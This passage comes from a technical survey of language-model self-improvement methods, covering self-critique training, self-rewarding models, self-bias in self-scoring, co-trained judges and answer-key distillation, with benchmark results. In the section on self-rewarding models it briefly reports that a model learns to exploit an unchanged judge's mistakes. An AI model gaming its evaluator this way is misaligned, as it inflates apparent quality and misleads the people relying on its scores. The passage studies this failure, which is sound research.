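| 13B | 12.6% → 15.9% | 48.2% → 49.7% | 72.2% → 68.9% |
| 70B | 20.2% → 25.8% | 72.3% → 73.9% | 72.8% → 72.3% |

The win rates are from AlpacaEval 2.0. The 70B model's answers became about 8% longer, which may have raised its win rate, but the 13B model improved even though its answers became slightly shorter. The 7B model's average over four benchmarks fell by a point. As in the first stage, all these scores are for revised answers.

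The last column, which shows how often a model's scores ranked two answers in the same order as people did, is more worrying. The 7B model's agreement with people fell by 6.2 points, or 31 of the 500 pairs, while the 70B model's hardly changed. This stage contained no critique data, so the smaller models may have lost the skill, as Vicuna did when it was trained without GPT-4's corpus. A third stage for the 7B model would start with a worse judge than the second did.

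### A model that scores its own answers

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a related method without revision. A model writes several answers to each prompt, scores them, and is trained on its own rankings with preference optimisation. The improved model then repeats the process.

This method also has a preparatory stage, with two sets of seed examples. One contains instructions and answers written by people. The other teaches the model to judge, using examples that show an instruction and an answer, followed by a written justification and a score out of 5, with credit for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The judging examples improved results but weren't strictly necessary, since a model that follows instructions can already score an answer when asked. A follow-up, *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), built its judging set from 2,000 examples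 in an existing collection of scored answers and added explanations of the rankings. It describes two or three rounds as typical for such methods.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that the original design improves the answers but not the judge. As the answers get better, an unchanged judge can no longer tell them apart, and the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Meta-Rewarding, a later version, adds a third role in which the model evaluates its own judgements, and also trains the model on those comparisons.

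### Self-bias

A model that consistently overrates its own answers causes trouble in every version of this loop. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured self-bias as the average difference between the score a model gives its own output and the true score:

bias = average of (model's score − true score)

In one experiment, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini translated sentences from Yoruba, a West African language, into English and revised their translations ten times. A human rater scored 50 examples from the start and the end, on a scale from −25 to 0, where 0 is a perfect translation. Bias, the amount by which a model's scores for its own translations exceeded the human's, rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points for GPT-4, from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini, and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5. The translations became more fluent, but the rater found no measurable improvement in accuracy.

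GPT-4 translated a sentence about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic but no longer were as "we have four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". Both GPT-4 and a human rater scored this translation −11. After two revisions, the meaning had barely changed and the human rater still gave it −11, but GPT-4 raised its own score to 0.

Part of the increase in bias comes from the procedure itself. The models accepted a revision only if they scored it higher than the previous version, so the scores they gave themselves could rise but never fall. If the scores rise while the real quality stays the same, the bias grows. SELF and Self-Refinement Tuning filter revisions in much the same way, so the result applies to those methods too, even though Xu and colleagues did no training.

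Choosing among more candidates made the bias worse. Llama 2 7B overrated its translation by 8.8 points on average when it wrote only one, and by 20.9 points when it picked the best of 32 by its own score. The highest score tends to go to an answer that the judge has overrated, and a bigger pool contains more of those. This is a reason not to write more answers per question unless the judge is fairly good.

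Accurate external feedback reversed the pattern. A separate model with access to a human translation marked the location and severity of GPT-4's errors without correcting them. Over two revisions, GPT-4 changed "rats" to "mice" and stopped describing them as diabetic. The human score rose from −11 to −1, which shows that GPT-4 was already able to write a nearly perfect translation.

### Training the judge as well

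If the judge limits self-improvement, training should improve the judge as well as the answers. *Refining Large Language Models with Self-Generated Data Through Iterative Training* proposes a "co-evolved self-critique" framework that trains both over repeated rounds. It reports that Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models got better at following instructions and at telling good answers from bad.

*Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* tests a similar idea. One model writes answers, and another writes a rubric, a list of criteria for judging them. The rubric writer is rewarded when its criteria lead a fixed judge to rank two of the first model's answers correctly. Some pairs compare a current answer with an earlier one. Alternating between training the two models gave an average score of 69.5 on twelve benchmarks, compared with 68.4 to 68.7 for training them one after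 the other and 66.7 for using rubrics written by GPT-4.1. Updating the rubric writer alongside the answer writer therefore added about a point, and fitting the criteria to the model's own answers added more.

DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in 2025, applies the same principle to mathematical proofs. As described earlier, its training in self-assessment went well beyond imitating critiques. Shao and colleagues trained a verifier on mathematicians' scores, used a second model to check that the flaws it reported were real, and rewarded the proof writer for assessing its own proofs honestly. They then alternated between improving the two models, first using the verifier to train a better proof writer, whose proofs were harder to check. The researchers used more computation to verify these proofs and trained the verifier with the results as labels, without further human scoring.

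The verifier started from expert scores on real proofs, and the system extended those judgements with labels based on repeated checks. The later labels are only as good as those checks, but the expert scores gave the verifier a much firmer base than SELF had.

### When an answer key stays in the loop

Self-Distillation Zero avoids self-judgement in its second phase by continuing to check answers against a key. In the first phase, the model had learned to revise after a control phrase that says whether its first answer was right. He and colleagues now use two copies of that model. The student answers a question, and a program checks the answer. The teacher reads the question (x), the student's whole answer (y) and the matching control phrase (p). It then predicts each token as if it were writing a revision that began like the student's answer. The loss is

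loss = Σₜ KL( P(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ P_teacher(· | x, y, p, y₍<t₎) )

where y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before token t. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. The student therefore gets a correction at every token, from a teacher that knows how the attempt turned out.

In wrong answers, most of the disagreement fell on a small share of the tokens, while in right answers it was spread more evenly. In one wrong answer, the tokens with the most disagreement were part of a faulty symmetry argument, and the teacher favoured tokens that led towards a correct solution with coordinates.

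The second phase raised the average on eight benchmarks from 57.6% to 60.3% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and from 50.3% to 51.5% for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. It also halved the length of Qwen's answers, because Qwen more often avoided mistakes from the start rather than writing out a wrong attempt and starting again. This is the clearest case of training in revision improving a model's first answers, since accuracy rose while the visible revising went away.

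The first phase was necessary. Applying the second phase directly to the original Qwen gave only marginal improvements and didn't make it better at revising.

The teacher stays fixed during this phase, and progress on one mathematics collection levelled off after about 400 steps. By then the student was at least as good at revising as its teacher, gaining 5.3 points from a revision compared with the teacher's 5.0. When the researchers replaced the teacher with the student and continued training, accuracy rose by at least three more points and hadn't levelled off when they stopped. They report replacing the teacher only once, with one model, so it is unclear how long the process could continue.

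The variety of answers didn't shrink here, as Qwen and Olmo also became more likely to solve a problem at least once in eight attempts. *Critique-GRPO* (2025), which adds a model's critiques of its own answers to reinforcement learning with numerical rewards, likewise reports better results than ordinary reinforcement learning with anywhere from one to 256 attempts. The loss of variety that Song and colleagues saw may therefore come from filtering by the model's own verdicts rather than from self-training itself.

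The drawback is that every question needs a known answer or a set of tests. He et al. leave tasks without these as an open problem.

### Blind spots when no outside check remains

A labeller such as GPT-4 misses some kinds of mistake, and a student trained on its critiques learns to miss them too. In the first stage, this limits how good the student gets. In the second, the student trains on data selected using its own verdicts, so the mistakes it misses become more common.

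Suppose a model filters 100 of its revised answers before training on them. 70 are right, 20 contain mistakes of a kind it usually detects, and 10 contain mistakes it never detects. If it rejects 7 of the right answers and 16 of the 20 with detectable mistakes, it keeps 77 answers. The share of right answers rises from 70% to 82%, but the share with mistakes it never detects also rises, from 10% to 13%. Even though the filter works as intended, the model trains on a higher proportion of the mistakes that it will approve again in the next round.

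Nothing inside the loop would reveal this. The model's own scores would rise, as GPT-4's did for its translation about the rats. Benchmark accuracy would also rise until the mistakes the model can notice were mostly gone. An answer key would catch any mistake that changed the final answer.

A different critic helps to the extent that it notices different things. Wu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *UniEvo-VL*, trained the image generator Qwen-Image-2512 on critiques of its own pictures. If the prompt asks for two red cups and the picture has three, the critic's comment leads to a new prompt that stresses exactly two. A teacher copy of the generator sees the new prompt, and the student learns to match it while seeing only the original. The critic itself stays fixed. These are the scores without any critique at test time:

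| Critic during training | GenEval (objects, numbers and positions) | Text in pictures |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.747 | 0.771 |
| Qwen's vision-language model | 0.808 | 0.761 |
| The same, keeping only new prompts that led to an approved picture | 0.818 | 0.790 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, a stronger outside model | 0.882 | 0.775 |

On GenEval, replacing the critic with a stronger one more than doubled the improvement, with the same generator and method. For text in pictures, the stronger critic made almost no difference, and checking that each correction worked helped more. Training also made pictures slightly worse for prompts that the original model had handled well. This may be because the method skips pictures that the critic accepts, so the generator gets less practice at keeping what already works.

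A model without an outside critic can still judge its answers in several ways. Song and colleagues found that the same model's verdicts often differed between methods, such as labeling an answer "correct" or "incorrect" and giving it a reasoned score out of 10. For Qwen 2 72B, each of three methods alone gave a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points, while keeping only the answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.65. Combining methods removes mistakes that a single method misses, but not those that come from something the model doesn't know.
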